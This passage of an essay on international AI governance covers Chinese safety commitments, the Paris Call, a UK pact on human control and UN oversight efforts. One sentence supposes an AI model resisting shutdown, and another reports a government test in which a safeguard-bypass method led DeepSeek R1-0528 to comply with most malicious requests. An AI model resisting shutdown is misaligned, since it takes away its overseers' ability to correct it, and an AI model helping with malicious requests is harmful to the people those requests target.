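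If China's leaders wanted a limit, they could probably impose it faster than Washington could. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many generative AI services to the public. The rules were designed largely to control political content, but they show that the state can hold back a product. China would find it harder to convince other governments that it was applying the same limits to its own military and security agencies.

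Chinese developers have made voluntary promises much like those of American developers. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul commitments, though none of them was among the 12 signers that had published safety frameworks by March 2025. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed separate commitments through an industry alliance, promising to test their models for dangers, set up safety teams and be more open about risks.

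Anthropic reports that as of 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. It also cites a test in which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common method of bypassing models' safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

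Both sources have a stake in the comparison, but that can't easily explain so large a gap. The gap suggests that a treaty should set standards for safeguards as well as training, because a slower Chinese model that helps anyone who asks could still be dangerous. It is much weaker evidence of whether Chinese companies would obey a limit their own government enforced.

### Paris, London and the United Nations

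Other governments have tried to start without the two leading powers, the United States and China. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). This agreement is separate from France's 2018 call on cyberattacks.

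The signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI and Anthropic were already bringing in outside evaluators, so the testing promise added almost nothing to what they did. The signers could have strengthened the document by including a date, a list of the models they would have tested and a commitment to publish the results. The shared alerts may prove more useful, because they could warn countries outside the channel between the United States and China.

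OpenAI had made stronger statements two months earlier. In a post quoted in ABC News's *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, promised to argue for compatible international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop". Altman added that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". The Paris Call included neither idea as a commitment.

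Hassabis has backed the British prime minister's proposed pact on human control of AI. His support matters because Google DeepMind is based in London and Google had stayed out of the Paris Call. Nearly every government, including China's, could accept the principle, since Xi says much the same. The pact will therefore have little effect unless it defines control. A useful definition might require, for instance, that before training a stronger model, a developer show it can shut down an existing one that is resisting.

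The United Nations is the only forum that includes everyone. On 23 November its secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting of governments. That September, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any central control of AI by international bodies.

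The General Assembly could adopt a framework over American objections, but it could not make the United States comply. Developers have no vote there, though they can lobby their own government and offer the technical help that most delegations lack. They would also need patience, because the International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, more than three years after President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953. A working AI inspectorate within a year of Guterres's appeal would be unusually fast by comparison.
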